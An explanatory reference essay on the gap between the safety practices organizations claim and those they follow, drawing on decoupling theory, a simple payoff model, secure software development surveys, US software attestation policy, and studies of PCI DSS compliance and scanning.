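# What Makes Organizations Adopt the Safety Practices They Say They Value

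## The gap between stated and actual practice, and how it is measured

Most large organizations have written safety rules, and many only partly follow them. A safety practice is something an organization does repeatedly to prevent harm, including security measures such as installing software updates or making backups. A control is a single required safeguard, such as a login that needs a second proof of identity besides the password. Sociologists, management scholars and computer scientists have studied for about fifty years why organizations don't always follow their own rules. The question now also applies to companies that develop artificial intelligence, several of which have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities.

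For example, regulations on medical records commonly require hospital staff to have personal logins and keep their passwords secret. For *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations*, Koppel, Smith and colleagues interviewed and observed hundreds of medical workers. They saw whole hospital units share one password to a medical device, with the password taped to the device, and found locked emergency supply rooms with the code written on the door. The clinicians accepted that security controls matter but bypassed them to treat patients. The researchers concluded that such workarounds were the norm and mostly went unnoticed.

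Hassidim, Korach and colleagues, in *Prevalence of Sharing Access Credentials in Electronic Medical Records*, asked 299 medical staff through an anonymous online form in Hebrew whether a colleague had ever given them a login, and 220 (73.6%) said yes. This figure is no guide to the rate in hospitals generally, because the researchers recruited through their own contacts and Facebook groups, and only 300 of the roughly 2,500 people who saw the survey began it. The reasons people gave are more useful. About 77% of students said they had no account of their own although their duties required one, against 28% of working staff. The hospitals required personal logins but had not issued enough for everyone to comply.

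### Two kinds of decoupling

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, gave the classic account of how this happens. Organizations adopt offices, policies and programs partly because laws, professions and public opinion treat them as marks of a properly run organization. Adopting them brings legitimacy and resources whether or not they improve the work. But general rules do not fit every particular task, so following them all to the letter makes an organization less efficient, and rules from different sources conflict. An organization that refused the rules, or openly admitted that they do not fit, would lose the legitimacy it wanted. So it keeps the formal structure and lets daily work diverge from it. Managers delegate to professionals, leave goals vague, avoid collecting data on results and make inspection ceremonial. Adopting a rule on paper without following it is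 called policy–practice decoupling.

The theory also predicts that the gap will be widest where outsiders can't easily judge the product and so can't discipline the producer. Meyer and Rowan contrasted car makers with schools. Customers and governments can inspect each car, but it is harder for anyone to discredit a high school graduate. Security seems more like schooling, because a year without a break-in may mean that the defenses were good or that no one attacked.

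Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that this picture had become incomplete. As growing demands for transparency and accountability push organizations to do what their policies require, a different gap, between means and ends, becomes more common and more consequential. Means–ends decoupling occurs when an organization follows a rule that does little to reduce the harm in question. Password rules can also show this gap. A medical informatics officer told Koppel and colleagues that routine password expiry "forces everyone to write down their password", so a hospital can enforce expiry perfectly and end up with more passwords on sticky notes.

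Bromley and Powell expected organizations in this position to grow more complex internally, keep reforming themselves and divert resources from their core goals. Stricter checking reduces policy–practice decoupling but can worsen means–ends decoupling, because an inspector who checks that passwords expire on time will give full marks to the hospital with the sticky notes. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) argues that ethics work at technology companies may well be an example of means–ends decoupling.

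### Why a sincere organization falls short

Such gaps can exist without hypocrisy. Meyer and Rowan described the confidence and good faith that ceremony generates as "in no way fraudulent". People in a decoupled organization assume that their colleagues are doing their jobs, and this assumption lets the work proceed. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews inside and outside the firms. It found that firms under identical pressures decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Where parts of a firm responded without firm-wide coordination, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unplanned.

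The most obvious reason people fail to follow safety practices they sincerely value is that the practices take time and effort, often from someone whose job is something else. One physician told Koppel and colleagues about a dictation system that logged users out after five minutes and took a minute to log back into, which the physician estimated consumed almost an hour and a half of a 14-hour day. *Cyber Security Behaviour In Organisations* (2020), a review of the research, lists perceived costs and benefits, to the employee and to the organization, among the key factors in whether staff comply. Deadlines have the same effect over shorter periods. In *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use*, hospital staff attributed login sharing to a lack of time or free computers, and one doctor imagined a busy colleague on the telephone saying "Just fix it, I'm busy".

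Sometimes a practice goes undone because nobody is sure whose job it is. According to the National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025), some British government departments did not understand how responsibility was divided between the Cabinet Office's security group and the National Cyber Security Centre, the country's technical authority. In several departments, more than half of the cyber security posts were vacant. The Australian parliament's computing department had a working group to coordinate security, but it did not meet during the twelve months covered by an audit described in IDM's *Parliament House Falls Short on Essential Eight*. Such a group can lapse without anyone deciding to end it.

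The last reason is that much of the benefit of a safety practice goes to outsiders, which would be true even in a well-staffed organization with clear duties. In June 2024 a cyberattack hit a company that supplied pathology services to hospitals in south-east London. The National Audit Office counted 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures postponed at two hospital trusts. The supplier had its own losses, but patients bore the delays. Even if its managers sincerely regret such an event, a firm that weighs only its own losses will spend too little on preventing it.

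### Four ways to measure the gap

Opinion surveys deserve the least trust, self-scores deserve more, and independent assessments more still. Measured harm deserves the most trust, with a large reservation about the existing data.

In the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), a yearly study by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), 72% of businesses said senior management considered cyber security a high priority. Only 30% had carried out a risk assessment that covered it, 47% required two-factor login, and 25% had a formal plan for responding to an incident. Part of this gap is harmless, since a shop with four employees may manage without a formal plan. Large businesses were more likely to have one (76%, against 21% of the smallest). The firms also reported their own practices, and people underreport what they should not be doing. Most interviewees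 in *Persisting workarounds* denied sharing logins, but five members of the same hospital's support team knew it went on.

A self-score is better evidence than an opinion because the organization grades itself against a fixed list of controls, and someone can later check the grades. Such scores, which American defense contractors have used, often feed into an attestation, an organization's formal statement that it meets a requirement. But self-scores can be wrong. The ANAO, Australia's national audit office, examined government agencies' self-assessments for 2018–19 against four security controls that the government had made mandatory in 2013. Three of the agencies claimed to have fully implemented at least one of the four, and two of those three were wrong. One was the Attorney-General's Department, which runs the security framework but had not fully implemented operating system patching.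 None of the seven agencies examined for all four controls had them all in place.

Three agencies are too few to yield an error rate. It matters more that the bodies in charge of the policy had no process for verifying any agency's score. Brandon How's *Govt urged to end reliance on ‘inadequate’ cyber self-assessments* reported that an Australian parliamentary committee had also found "persistent optimism bias" in agencies' reporting and wanted external checks. "Optimism" fits much of the misreporting, since an agency that overrates its own patching is no better protected against attack.

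An independent assessment is a check by someone other than the organization being checked, whoever pays for it. Until 2023, British government departments filled in an annual "health check" that no one validated. Officials used it to estimate that 25% of government organizations met the minimum standards in 2022. Britain then introduced GovAssure, under which departments still scored themselves but outside reviewers examined the evidence. In the first year, 35 departments scored 72 critical systems, and reviewers assessed 58 of them. The results showed that basic controls were at low levels of maturity across departments, and officials told ministers that the risk was extremely high. The National Audit Office judged the new data far more reliable than the health check data. But it noted that departments chose how many systems to submit, and that the scheme excluded outdated "legacy" systems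 still in use, of which departments reported at least 228.

People also behave differently when they know they are being checked. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, summarized a study at an 800-bed Canadian hospital in which two students secretly watched whether staff cleaned their hands when they should. The students recorded compliance on 50% of 1,597 occasions, while the hospital's own auditors reported 83.7% over the same two months. The difference was 19 points for physicians and almost 41 for nurses, who work on one unit consistently and may recognize the auditors more easily. An unannounced assessment therefore comes closer to measuring an organization's usual practice than an announced one, which measures what it can do on the day.

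Of these measures, only measured harm can reveal means–ends decoupling, because it counts what the practice is supposed to reduce. In security, the harm data are poor. DSIT's figures include only breaches that organizations noticed and were willing to report, so a firm that installs better monitoring may appear to get worse. The median perceived cost of a business's most disruptive breach was £0, and even at the 95th percentile it was £4,000. Yet the British Library put the direct cost of a single attack in October 2023 at £600,000 by the following March. When most of the damage comes from rare events, a year without a serious breach is almost no evidence about one organization's defenses. Harm data are the best measure when someone collects them in the same way across many organizations over several years. For judging a single organization, an unannounced independent assessment is better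 evidence.

### Levers, and a simple model of the choice

A lever is an outside pressure used to change what an organization does. A procurement rule makes a safety practice a condition of winning a contract. Liability lets people harmed by a firm recover their losses in court. A law can require the practice and penalize neglect. Insurers exert pressure through underwriting, the decision whether to cover a customer, at what price and on what conditions. But insurance can also create moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss.

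A small model, which is this reference's own simplification and comes from no published source, makes it easier to see what each lever affects. A firm can do nothing, claim the practice without doing it, or do it. Let *c* be the cost of the practice, *H* the expected harm it avoids, and *s* the share of that harm the firm would bear. Let *q* be the chance that someone catches a false claim, *F* the penalty if they do, and *R* the reward for appearing to comply, such as a contract or cheaper insurance.

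A firm that does the practice ends up with *R* − *c*. A firm that only claims it gets *R* − *sH* − *qF*. Doing it is the better choice when *R* − *c* is greater than *R* − *sH* − *qF*. *R* stands on both sides and cancels, which leaves:

*c* < *sH* + *qF*

Suppose that *c* = $2m, *H* = $5m, *s* = 0.2, *F* = $10m and *R* = $3m.

| Choice | Payoff | If *q* = 0.02 | If *q* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −*sH* | −$1.0m | −$1.0m |
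| Only claim it | *R* − *sH* − *qF* | $1.8m | $0 |
| Do it | *R* − *c* | $1.0m | $1.0m |

In this example, a safety practice costs the firm $2m and prevents $5m of harm, but only $1m of that harm would fall on the firm itself. If a false claim has a 2% chance of being detected, the firm says it follows the practice but doesn't. It switches to following the practice when the chance of detection reaches 10%, so it does follow it at 20%.

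At the 2% detection rate, the reward *R* leads the firm to claim falsely that it follows the practice. Without *R*, it would neither follow the practice nor claim to. A buyer who pays extra for safe suppliers but never checks them is therefore paying for claims. Liability changes *s*, audits change *q*, and fraud penalties change *F*. Insurance that covers losses unconditionally lowers *s*. If it halves the firm's share to 0.1, detection has to reach 15% before the firm adopts the practice. Enforcement can also produce means–ends decoupling. If *H* is zero, so that the practice prevents nothing, the firm will still spend its $2m on it once detection passes 20%.

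The model treats the firm as a single decision-maker, though the person who signs the attestation may never have met the person who skips the update. It assumes that the firm knows *q* and *H*, which nobody knows precisely, and that it can pay *F*, which a firm near bankruptcy cannot. It ignores partly implemented practices, which are probably the most common kind. It also assumes that a firm caught lying keeps its reward; if the buyer takes the $3m back, the switch comes at about 8% instead of 10%. The most serious omission is the firm that wrongly believes its own claim. Such a firm never compares the payoffs, so a larger penalty will not change its behavior until someone shows it that the claim is false.

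## Secure software development: known methods, uneven use

Software companies have had published methods for writing safer programs for about twenty years. The methods target vulnerabilities, flaws that let an attacker make a program do something its makers did not intend. Most of the firms researchers have studied use some of these methods, but few use them consistently. Since 2021 the US government has tried to increase their use through a rule for its own suppliers and a voluntary pledge.

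### The methods and where they came from

A team that follows the methods begins with threat modeling. Before anyone writes code, developers sketch the system, list the ways someone could attack it and choose a defense for each. The developers of an online shop might notice that a dishonest customer could change the price the browser sends with an order, and have the shop's server look up the price instead. While the team writes the program, colleagues read each other's changes in code review, often with the help of static analysis, software that searches code for known dangerous patterns. In security testing, testers attack the running program, for example by feeding it malformed input or trying to open the administrator's pages from an ordinary account. Many firms also hire penetration testers, outside specialists who try to break in as a criminal would. The team then fixes the serious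 flaws before release.

Microsoft combined these steps into one process for its own products, the Security Development Lifecycle, and Michael Howard and Steve Lipner published it as a book in 2006. Two years later Gary McGraw, Sammy Migues and Brian Chess created the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), which describes what firms do rather than what they should do. Assessors interview about twenty people at a company, record which activities on a fixed list it carries out, and give it a scorecard that compares it with similar firms. The 2020 edition listed 121 activities.

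The third well-known framework is the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published version 1.1 in 2022. *Complying with Cybersecurity Legislation* (2026) lists many of the SSDF's practices, including following secure coding practices that suit the programming language, using build tools with protective features, reviewing code against the organization's own standards, shipping software with secure default settings, and having a policy for disclosing and fixing vulnerabilities.

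### What firms do

BSIMM has the longest record of which security practices companies actually use. In *Infiltrating Security into Development*, Weir, Migues and colleagues analyzed 322 assessments of 211 companies between 2008 and April 2020, focusing on the 43 activities that development teams carry out. Since 2015, twelve of the 43 have each appeared in more than half of the assessments, and about nine in ten assessments have included at least six of those twelve. The other activities were much rarer. Code review was mandatory on every project in only 35% of assessments, and secure coding standards were in use in 7%.

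The researchers had expected steady progress from 2008 onward, but average use declined unevenly until about 2015. Over the next five years, the use of activities that prevent flaws roughly doubled, and the use of activities that detect them rose by about 30%. The researchers chose the test for this rise after seeing it in the data, and they call the result indicative, not proven. Companies also abandoned practices. Among the 70 companies assessed more than once, mandatory code review was newly present in 20% of repeat assessments and had disappeared in 13%. The researchers attribute the disappearances to developers taking over work that security specialists used to police. The records can't show whether that is right or whether some companies found the rule too slow.

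These figures probably overstate adoption across the industry. Every company in the data had a dedicated software security group and had spent money and effort on an assessment. The median company had 800 developers. Two of the four authors worked for Synopsys, the company that compiled the BSIMM reports, and confidentiality agreements prevent outsiders from checking the data.

Ryan, Roedig and Stol (2023), in *Measuring Secure Coding Practice and Culture*, asked programmers at large about the same twelve activities. They recruited through social media, personal contacts and a conference talk, and received 1,100 responses from 59 countries, 962 of which passed screening. The table compares eight of the activities.

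| Activity | Assessments of BSIMM companies since 2015 (Weir and colleagues) | Programmers who report it at work (Ryan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Feed bugs found in live use back to developers | 78% | 78% |
| Track those bugs until someone fixes them | 73% | 68% |
| Can change code quickly during an attack | 69% | 62% |
| Use automated tools in code review | 72% | 59% |
| Keep basic host and network security in place | 89% | 66% |
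| Test that security features work | 67% | 31% |
| Have security-aware reviewers inspect security features | 84% | 35% |
| Hire outside penetration testers | 86% | 32% |

The two groups barely differ on handling bugs, which a software team has to do to keep its customers. They differ most on work that is done only for security and takes money or specialist time. Part of the difference may be ignorance, since 22.6% of the programmers didn't know whether their employer hired outside testers. But even if all of those employers did, the share of programmers whose employers hire outside testers would only reach about 54%.

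A firm can also carry out an activity without putting much work into it. Fewer than a fifth of the programmers said that their organization had a written secure coding policy. About 55% spent less than two hours a week on security, and nearly 20% spent no time on it. Of those who reported all twelve activities, 59% still spent less than two hours a week, though only 23 people reported all twelve. One respondent wrote that bugs and their fixes were in the correct tracking system but nobody had enough time to check the fixes. This process would look complete to an auditor, but it is an example of policy–practice decoupling. Ryan and colleagues caution that a few hours a week could be appropriate in some well-run workplaces.

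Developers generally know that published frameworks exist. *I have heard of it* (Wee, Kudriavtseva and Gadyatskaya, 2024) draws on 37 usable survey responses and interviews with eight practitioners, mostly from Singapore and the Netherlands and recruited largely through the researchers' own contacts. Only four of the 37 respondents knew none of the established frameworks. Twenty-one said their projects used a custom framework, although the paper elsewhere gives that share as 44%, equal to the share using published ones. None of the eight interviewees worked on a project that followed a published framework in full, and four could not name or describe one, including one who had heard of such frameworks but said, "I've never looked at it."

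The practitioners said they wanted a framework that was comprehensive enough for the project and fitted the way they already worked. Adapting a framework this way could be sensible, since general rules rarely fit every task, as Meyer and Rowan observed, but it could also be a way to leave out the inconvenient parts. Twenty-five of the 37 reported code review, but only twelve reported threat modeling, which requires more specialist knowledge. Wee and colleagues did not measure how well the home-made frameworks work, so it is unclear which explanation is right. Of the 29 who rated how well their project enforced its process, 13 said it did so almost fully. The main reasons for falling short were cost and a lack of time and guidance.

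Selva-Mora, Quesada-López and colleagues, in *Security Practices in Agile Development*, also found uneven use of security practices among 24 software professionals, mostly in Costa Rica, between December 2024 and September 2025. While 71% reported using security standards and requirements and 67% reported code review, only 29% reported penetration testing. Twenty-two of the 24 said they analyzed security and privacy risks at least sometimes, but for each activity in the requirements or design phase, at most six said they did it systematically. The sample is too small and too local to estimate industry-wide rates, but the gap between occasional and systematic use is large.

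It is harder to establish whether the practices reduce flaws. Ryan and colleagues describe an earlier study by Weir and co-authors, who surveyed 335 Android app developers and scanned one app from each. Apps by developers who claimed to use security techniques were no more secure than the others. The researchers suspected that the scanning tools had distorted the result, as had apps that used no encryption and so could not get it wrong. If so, the study is weak evidence about the practices. Otherwise, it shows either means–ends decoupling or developers overstating what they do. Weir and colleagues cite more encouraging research from outside software development. Among 2,386 healthcare organizations, those that invested in security before an incident had fewer failures than those that invested afterward. But careful organizations may both invest early and have fewer failures for other reasons.

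### What developers say makes them act

Larios-Vargas, Elazhary and colleagues (2022), in *DASP*, interviewed 19 engineers and nine security specialists from 25 companies in mid-2021. They sorted the answers into 33 drivers, things that have to happen or change before developers adopt security practices. The drivers fall into seven groups, which include the organization's culture, the developers' understanding of risk and the effort needed to use the tools.

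Some of the drivers come from within the team. Twenty-seven of the 28 interviewees talked about the effort of learning and applying security, 26 about awareness of risks and 25 about confidence in their skills. All 28 mentioned how colleagues and the wider profession treat security, and one engineer said, "if nobody else takes it seriously, I'll never take it seriously." Developers also judge whether their product needs protection. An engineer who worked on embedded systems, the software inside devices, thought security belonged at a higher level and said, "we do not care about the security of our code." These counts show how many interviewees discussed a subject, not how strongly it affects behavior. The interviewers asked directly about confidence and colleagues' habits, so it isn't surprising that nearly everyone discussed them.

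Other drivers depend on management. Twenty-seven interviewees mentioned whether the organization promotes or requires security, 23 mentioned whether it prioritizes security, and 18 mentioned whether it employs someone responsible for security. "Making it work is more important in my organization than doing it securely," one engineer said. A chief technology officer thought support from senior executives was probably the most important condition.

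Many of the obstacles that developers experience as their own also come from management, which controls the budget for training and tools. In Ryan and colleagues' survey, 51% of respondents said that nobody had ever offered them security or privacy training. Asked about a tool for coding more securely, 82% expected permission to use a free one, but only 52% expected their employer to pay for one. Lack of knowledge is still a problem. According to ADMIN Magazine's *IT Pros Report Lack of Familiarity with Secure Software Development*, 27% of software developers in a 2024 survey by the Linux Foundation and a partner organization were unfamiliar with secure development. But a course won't help developers much if their manager gives them no time to use what they learned.

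Managers also find prevention hard to justify. Weir and colleagues found that companies tend to adopt preventive activities slightly later than detection. They suggest that a flaw someone has already found justifies spending money, while nobody can point to the flaw that a threat model prevented. In the previous section's model, a manager can see the cost *c* on a timesheet but has to guess the avoided harm *H*.

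Outside rules came up less often. Only nine of Larios-Vargas and colleagues' interviewees mentioned compliance or external incentives, and five of those were security specialists. One specialist said that some companies might neglect security and accept contract penalties if that was better for the business, which is the choice the model predicts when *qF* is small. But Wee and colleagues' respondents named new legal or regulatory requirements more often than any other reason for changing their framework (eight answers, compared with three for an attack on their own company). The two findings are compatible if managers respond to the law and developers then experience the result as an instruction from their employer.

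### The Secure by Design pledge

In May 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US agency for civilian cyber defense, invited makers of business software to sign a voluntary pledge. The signers promised a good-faith effort toward seven goals within a year:

- expand multi-factor login;
- reduce default passwords;
- reduce whole classes of vulnerability;
- get more customers to install security updates;
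- publish a policy for people who report flaws;
- publish fuller vulnerability reports;
- give customers the data they need to investigate break-ins.

Sixty-eight companies signed the CISA pledge on the first day, and 248 had signed after six months. Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal*, a security vendor's article, later reported 367 signers.

CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* had loose terms. Each company could decide how to meet a goal and how to demonstrate that it had, for example by starting with a few products and publishing a plan for the rest. CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* carries a notice that the agency neither enforces nor verifies the pledge. Jack Cable, who helped lead the effort, said in The Record's *CISA’s Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress* that CISA would not necessarily remove companies that failed. The agency planned to link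 to each company's progress reports, so that missing reports would be visible, and to find a civil-society group to give an independent view.

At the six-month mark, Cable counted about 15 reports of concrete, measurable progress and said this exceeded expectations. Some reports included figures such as the share of users who had turned on multi-factor login. By mid-2025 CISA's page linked to reports from ten companies. Some of the changes were substantial. Snowflake, a data storage company, announced that it would block password-only logins by November 2025, and Microsoft set an October 2024 date for customers to turn on multi-factor login. But Google, whose improvements to secure coding Cable had praised, was not on the page. Absence from the page was the only penalty CISA had planned, yet customers could not take it as a sign that a company had done nothing.

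The reports can't show how much change the pledge caused, because nobody compared signers with similar firms that did not sign. Firms that had already scheduled an improvement had good reason to sign and announce it. In the model's terms, the pledge offered some reward *R* for appearing to comply but kept both *q* and *F* near zero, so it gave unwilling firms little reason to change. It may have helped willing ones. Around 150 people usually came to the monthly meetings where signers explained how they had made their changes, and the DASP interviews suggest that developers pay attention to what their peers do.

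### The federal software attestation

The government had more leverage as a customer. After intruders compromised an update from the software company SolarWinds in 2020 and used it to enter federal agencies, President Biden issued an executive order on cybersecurity in May 2021. In September 2022 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets rules for how agencies operate, issued memorandum M-22-18. It required agencies to obtain a supplier's attestation that it followed NIST's secure development guidance before using its software. Defense suppliers had separate security rules. The European Union has since put security duties for software makers into product law.

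The rule was slow to take effect. In June 2023, OMB changed the main deadlines with a second memorandum, M-23-16 (law firm Crowell & Moring, *Softening the Blow*, 2023). The memorandum also clarified that only the producer of the finished product had to attest (Inside Government Contracts, *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement*, 2026). If OMB granted an extension, an agency could keep using a product whose maker could not sign. The standard form appeared only in March 2024, almost three years after the executive order. The Trump administration later withdrew a Biden-era directive to write the form into the federal purchasing rules (Crowell & Moring, *Software De-Simplified*, 2026).

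On January 23, 2026, OMB rescinded both memoranda. Its director, Russell Vought, wrote in the memorandum *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) that the policy had imposed "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" and put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware and set security requirements that match their own risks. They may use the old attestation form, and they may require suppliers by contract to provide a list of their software's components on request. Under this memorandum, a supplier in late 2026 had to sign the attestation only if the agency buying its software asked for it.

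The standard form was in general use for at most 22 months, and nobody seems to have published a measurement of its effects. The most informed comment is *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* by Lipner, who co-wrote the Microsoft book and now directs SAFECode, an industry group for software security. Lipner did not find the attestation especially burdensome, and wrote that any organization with a mature security program would almost certainly meet the SSDF's requirements already. SAFECode's main complaint was that the attestation covered only some of the SSDF's practices. SAFECode's members include large firms with mature programs, so they are poor judges of the burden on a small supplier. But if Lipner is right, the attestation required nothing new of such firms, and any benefit had to come from the others, which could either improve their practices or sign anyway. There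 are no public figures on how many did each.

Vought's word "unproven" is therefore accurate, but a claim that the attestation had failed would also be unproven. None of the adoption studies could have detected an effect. The BSIMM data that Weir and colleagues used end in April 2020, and Ryan's and Wee's surveys closed before OMB issued its first memorandum. Selva-Mora and colleagues surveyed people while the rule was in force, but most of their 24 respondents worked in Costa Rica.

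## Payment card security: a private rule with paid assessors

Shops that take payment cards must follow a security standard written by the card companies, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). Visa released the first version in December 2004. In 2006 Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB set up the PCI Security Standards Council to maintain it. The standard's twelve requirements, which include encrypting card data in transit, restricting who can see it and testing systems regularly, break down into about 300 controls. There is much more evidence about how firms respond to PCI DSS than to the US government's software attestation, because PCI DSS is more than twenty years old and has outside assessors and published compliance figures.

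### A chain of contracts

To take cards, a shop needs an account with an acquiring bank, which receives the customers' payments through the card networks. The shop has a contract with the bank, and the bank has a contract with the card companies. The Council approves the assessors but does not enforce the standard, according to its *What is the involvement of the PCI SSC on the compliance validation* (2013). Each card company enforces it through its own program. Under Visa's *Account information security program and PCI*, the bank is responsible for its merchants' compliance, and Visa charges any penalty to the bank.

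The Council publishes no schedule of penalties. *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS* (Park and Hastings, 2025) cites industry sources that put the penalties at $5,000 to $100,000 a month, which might close a small shop but would hardly affect a large retailer. The paper also points out that the bank has a conflict of interest, because a merchant it punishes may move to another bank.

The checks depend on the merchant's size. In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2019) report that all merchants must fill in a self-assessment questionnaire and pass a quarterly scan, in which an approved scanning vendor probes their systems over the internet. Merchants with more than six million card transactions a year also need an on-site audit by a qualified security assessor, a firm on the Council's list. For merchants with between one and six million, the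 card company decides whether to require the audit. Mastercard planned to make merchants in that range pay for an outside assessor by the end of 2010, but according to American Banker it then made the audit optional.

The merchant chooses and pays the assessor and the scanning vendor. Most merchants are too small to need an audit, so the bank relies on the scan and on the merchant's answers to a questionnaire. Rahaman and colleagues examined the 340 questions in the longest version and found that 271 concerned company policies or features of the merchant's software that no outsider could check automatically. A scanner could check 31 of the other 69.

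After a breach, the card company takes charge of the response, which Visa's *What To Do If Compromised* (2026) describes as identifying the cards at risk, gathering forensic evidence and planning repairs. The card company may fine a merchant whose non-compliance led to the breach. Some US states mention PCI DSS in their laws, but Rahaman and colleagues found no direct legal penalty for a false answer on the questionnaire. A merchant that lies therefore risks a penalty mainly if criminals attack it and investigators discover the lie. In the first section's model, this makes *q*, the chance of getting caught, small for any merchant that expects no attack.

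### The test shop

To test how much a passing scan shows about a shop's security, Rahaman and colleagues built BuggyCart, a working online shop with 35 security flaws that they could switch on and off. A scanner could in principle detect 29 of them from outside. The other six concerned stored data, such as keeping the card's security code in the shop's database, which no outside scan can detect. The Council's rules required a merchant to fix 26 of the 29 detectable flaws before it could pass.

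The researchers ordered scans from six services as ordinary customers would. Four were on the Council's approved list, and the other two were unapproved services of a kind the researchers had found some website owners using. Each service first scanned the shop with every flaw switched on. The researchers then fixed only what the service required, had the shop scanned again and counted the flaws left once it passed. They kept the vendors anonymous.

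| Service | On approved list | List price | Flaws detected (of 29) | Fixes needed to pass | Flaws left after passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | Yes | $2,190 a year | 21 | 21 | 7 |
| Scanner 5 | Yes | $250 a year | 16 | 13 | 15 |
| Scanners 1 and 4 | Yes | $2,995 and $495 a year | 17 | 10 | 18 |
| Scanner 6 | No | $59 a quarter | 16 | 9 | 20 |
| Scanner 3 | No | $67 a month | 7 | 3 | 25 |

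Scanners 1 and 4 share a row because Scanner 4 uses Scanner 1's equipment, though it costs a sixth as much. The last two columns don't always add up to 29 because the paper's tallies are slightly inconsistent. Price was a poor guide to strictness, since the $250 service required more repairs than the $2,995 one.

Some flaws got through because no service noticed them. None of the six reported that the shop sent customers' login details over an unencrypted connection, and none found either of the two places where an attacker could type database commands into a login form, a well-known flaw called SQL injection. These misses partly reflect the limits of scanning from outside, since the services had evidently looked, sending the shop between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests each. The researchers also tried four general-purpose website scanners on the flaws the PCI services had missed. The two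 commercial scanners found none of them, and the two free ones found one each.

The services also let through flaws that they had found, which the difficulty of scanning does not excuse. All six noticed that anyone on the internet could reach the shop's database, an automatic failure under the Council's guide, but only Scanners 2 and 5 demanded a repair. Scanners 1 and 4 detected seven flaws that they did not require the shop to fix. Repair was mandatory for five of these, including a security certificate issued for the wrong website, and optional for the other two. Overall, five of the six services broke the guide's rules by passing a shop with flaws that should have failed it.

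The researchers tested only four of the 97 vendors on the Council's approved list at the time, and chose them partly because they were affordable. They used free trials for two, although they say the trial and paid versions had the same features. They withheld the vendors' names because some vendors' terms forbid customers to publish test results. Such terms also make it hard for merchants who want a strict scanner to find one.

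### 1,203 real shops

The team then wrote its own scanner and ran it on 1,203 websites that took card payments, using 17 of the 29 tests and leaving out any that might disturb a live site. The scanner found at least one flaw on 94% of the sites, and 86% (1,031 sites) had a flaw serious enough that they should have failed their scan. Customers could send sensitive information over an unencrypted connection on 14% of the sites, 9% ran remote-access software with known vulnerabilities, and 5% had a database open to the internet.

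The 86% figure depends heavily on one test, which 63% of the sites failed because they loaded another company's code without checking whether it had been altered. Criminals do use such code to steal card numbers, but only one of the six services had detected this flaw in the test shop. Whether the flaw should have failed a site in 2019 is debatable, because only later versions of the standard had explicit rules about such code on payment pages. Without that test, the failure rate would still be between 43% and 66%. The lower bound comes from the 520 sites that had at least two disqualifying flaws, and so at least one besides unchecked code.

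The researchers could not see the sites' certificates but assumed that most had passed a scan, because banks require one. If so, the scanning vendors missed or waived the flaws. Otherwise, the banks let merchants operate without passing scans. A member of the Council told the researchers that banks and card companies need automatic ways to inspect compliance reports, which suggests that many reports get little attention.

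### Verizon's compliance figures

Verizon, a telecommunications company that also sells PCI assessments, has published a long series of reports on large merchants, which have on-site audits. Its figures come from interim assessments, done several months before the final annual one. Nearly all the firms had passed an earlier annual assessment, so the interim one measures whether they have kept their controls in place since then. A firm counts as fully compliant only if every applicable control is in place.

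The table combines Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024) with earlier figures from eWeek's *PCI DSS Compliance Is Low but Shows Improvement* (2014) and Digital Transactions.

| Year assessed | Fully compliant at interim assessment | Average share of controls missing |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 11.1% | not given |
| 2014 | 20% | not given |
| 2015 | 48.4% | 6.8% |
| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| 2017 | 52.2% | 7.2% |
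| 2018 | 36.7% | 7.2% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
| 2021 | 38.9% | 5.9% |
| 2022 | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

Full compliance peaked in 2016 and has mostly fallen since. But the average firm was missing fewer controls in 2023 than in 2016, even though nearly four times as many firms were fully compliant in 2016. A firm missing one of hundreds of controls counts as a failure, just like a firm missing fifty. The 32.4% figure for 2022 is the share of organizations that had every control in place partway through the year, but Park and Hastings treat it as the share that comply with PCI DSS.

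Verizon blames the 2023 drop partly on the work of preparing for a new version of the standard. The sample may also have contributed. In 2018 the database held about 2,400 assessment reports and was growing by about 400 a year, according to Digital Transactions' *Full PCI Compliance Drops for the First Time in Six Years*. The 2023 percentages fit a sample of about 63 organizations, of which nine were fully compliant. Verizon says the latest data came from six assessment firms, including itself, and may not represent all assessments.

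Verizon also has a commercial interest in the results, since firms that worry about lapses are likely to buy more of its help. But its figures match what outsiders would expect from an annual check. Security Magazine (2015), summarizing a Reuters report on Verizon's findings, reported that most firms tend to upgrade their security only as the annual check approaches. The exact percentages are not very reliable, but the share of firms that kept every control in place was never much more than half in any year.

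### Why certified firms still get breached

A certificate only shows that an organization passed an assessment at one point in time. The payment processor CardSystems told the New York Times that it had passed an independent audit in December 2003 and received Visa's approval in June 2004. Intruders later exposed the data of 40 million cardholders, and CardSystems admitted to storing card data that the standard forbids anyone to keep. A Council spokesperson told Vaas (2007), for *Security Experts*, that no compliant organization had ever suffered a breach. This claim is hard to test because, after a breach, investigators will usually find a control that had lapsed. It is also little help to a bank that relied on the certificate.

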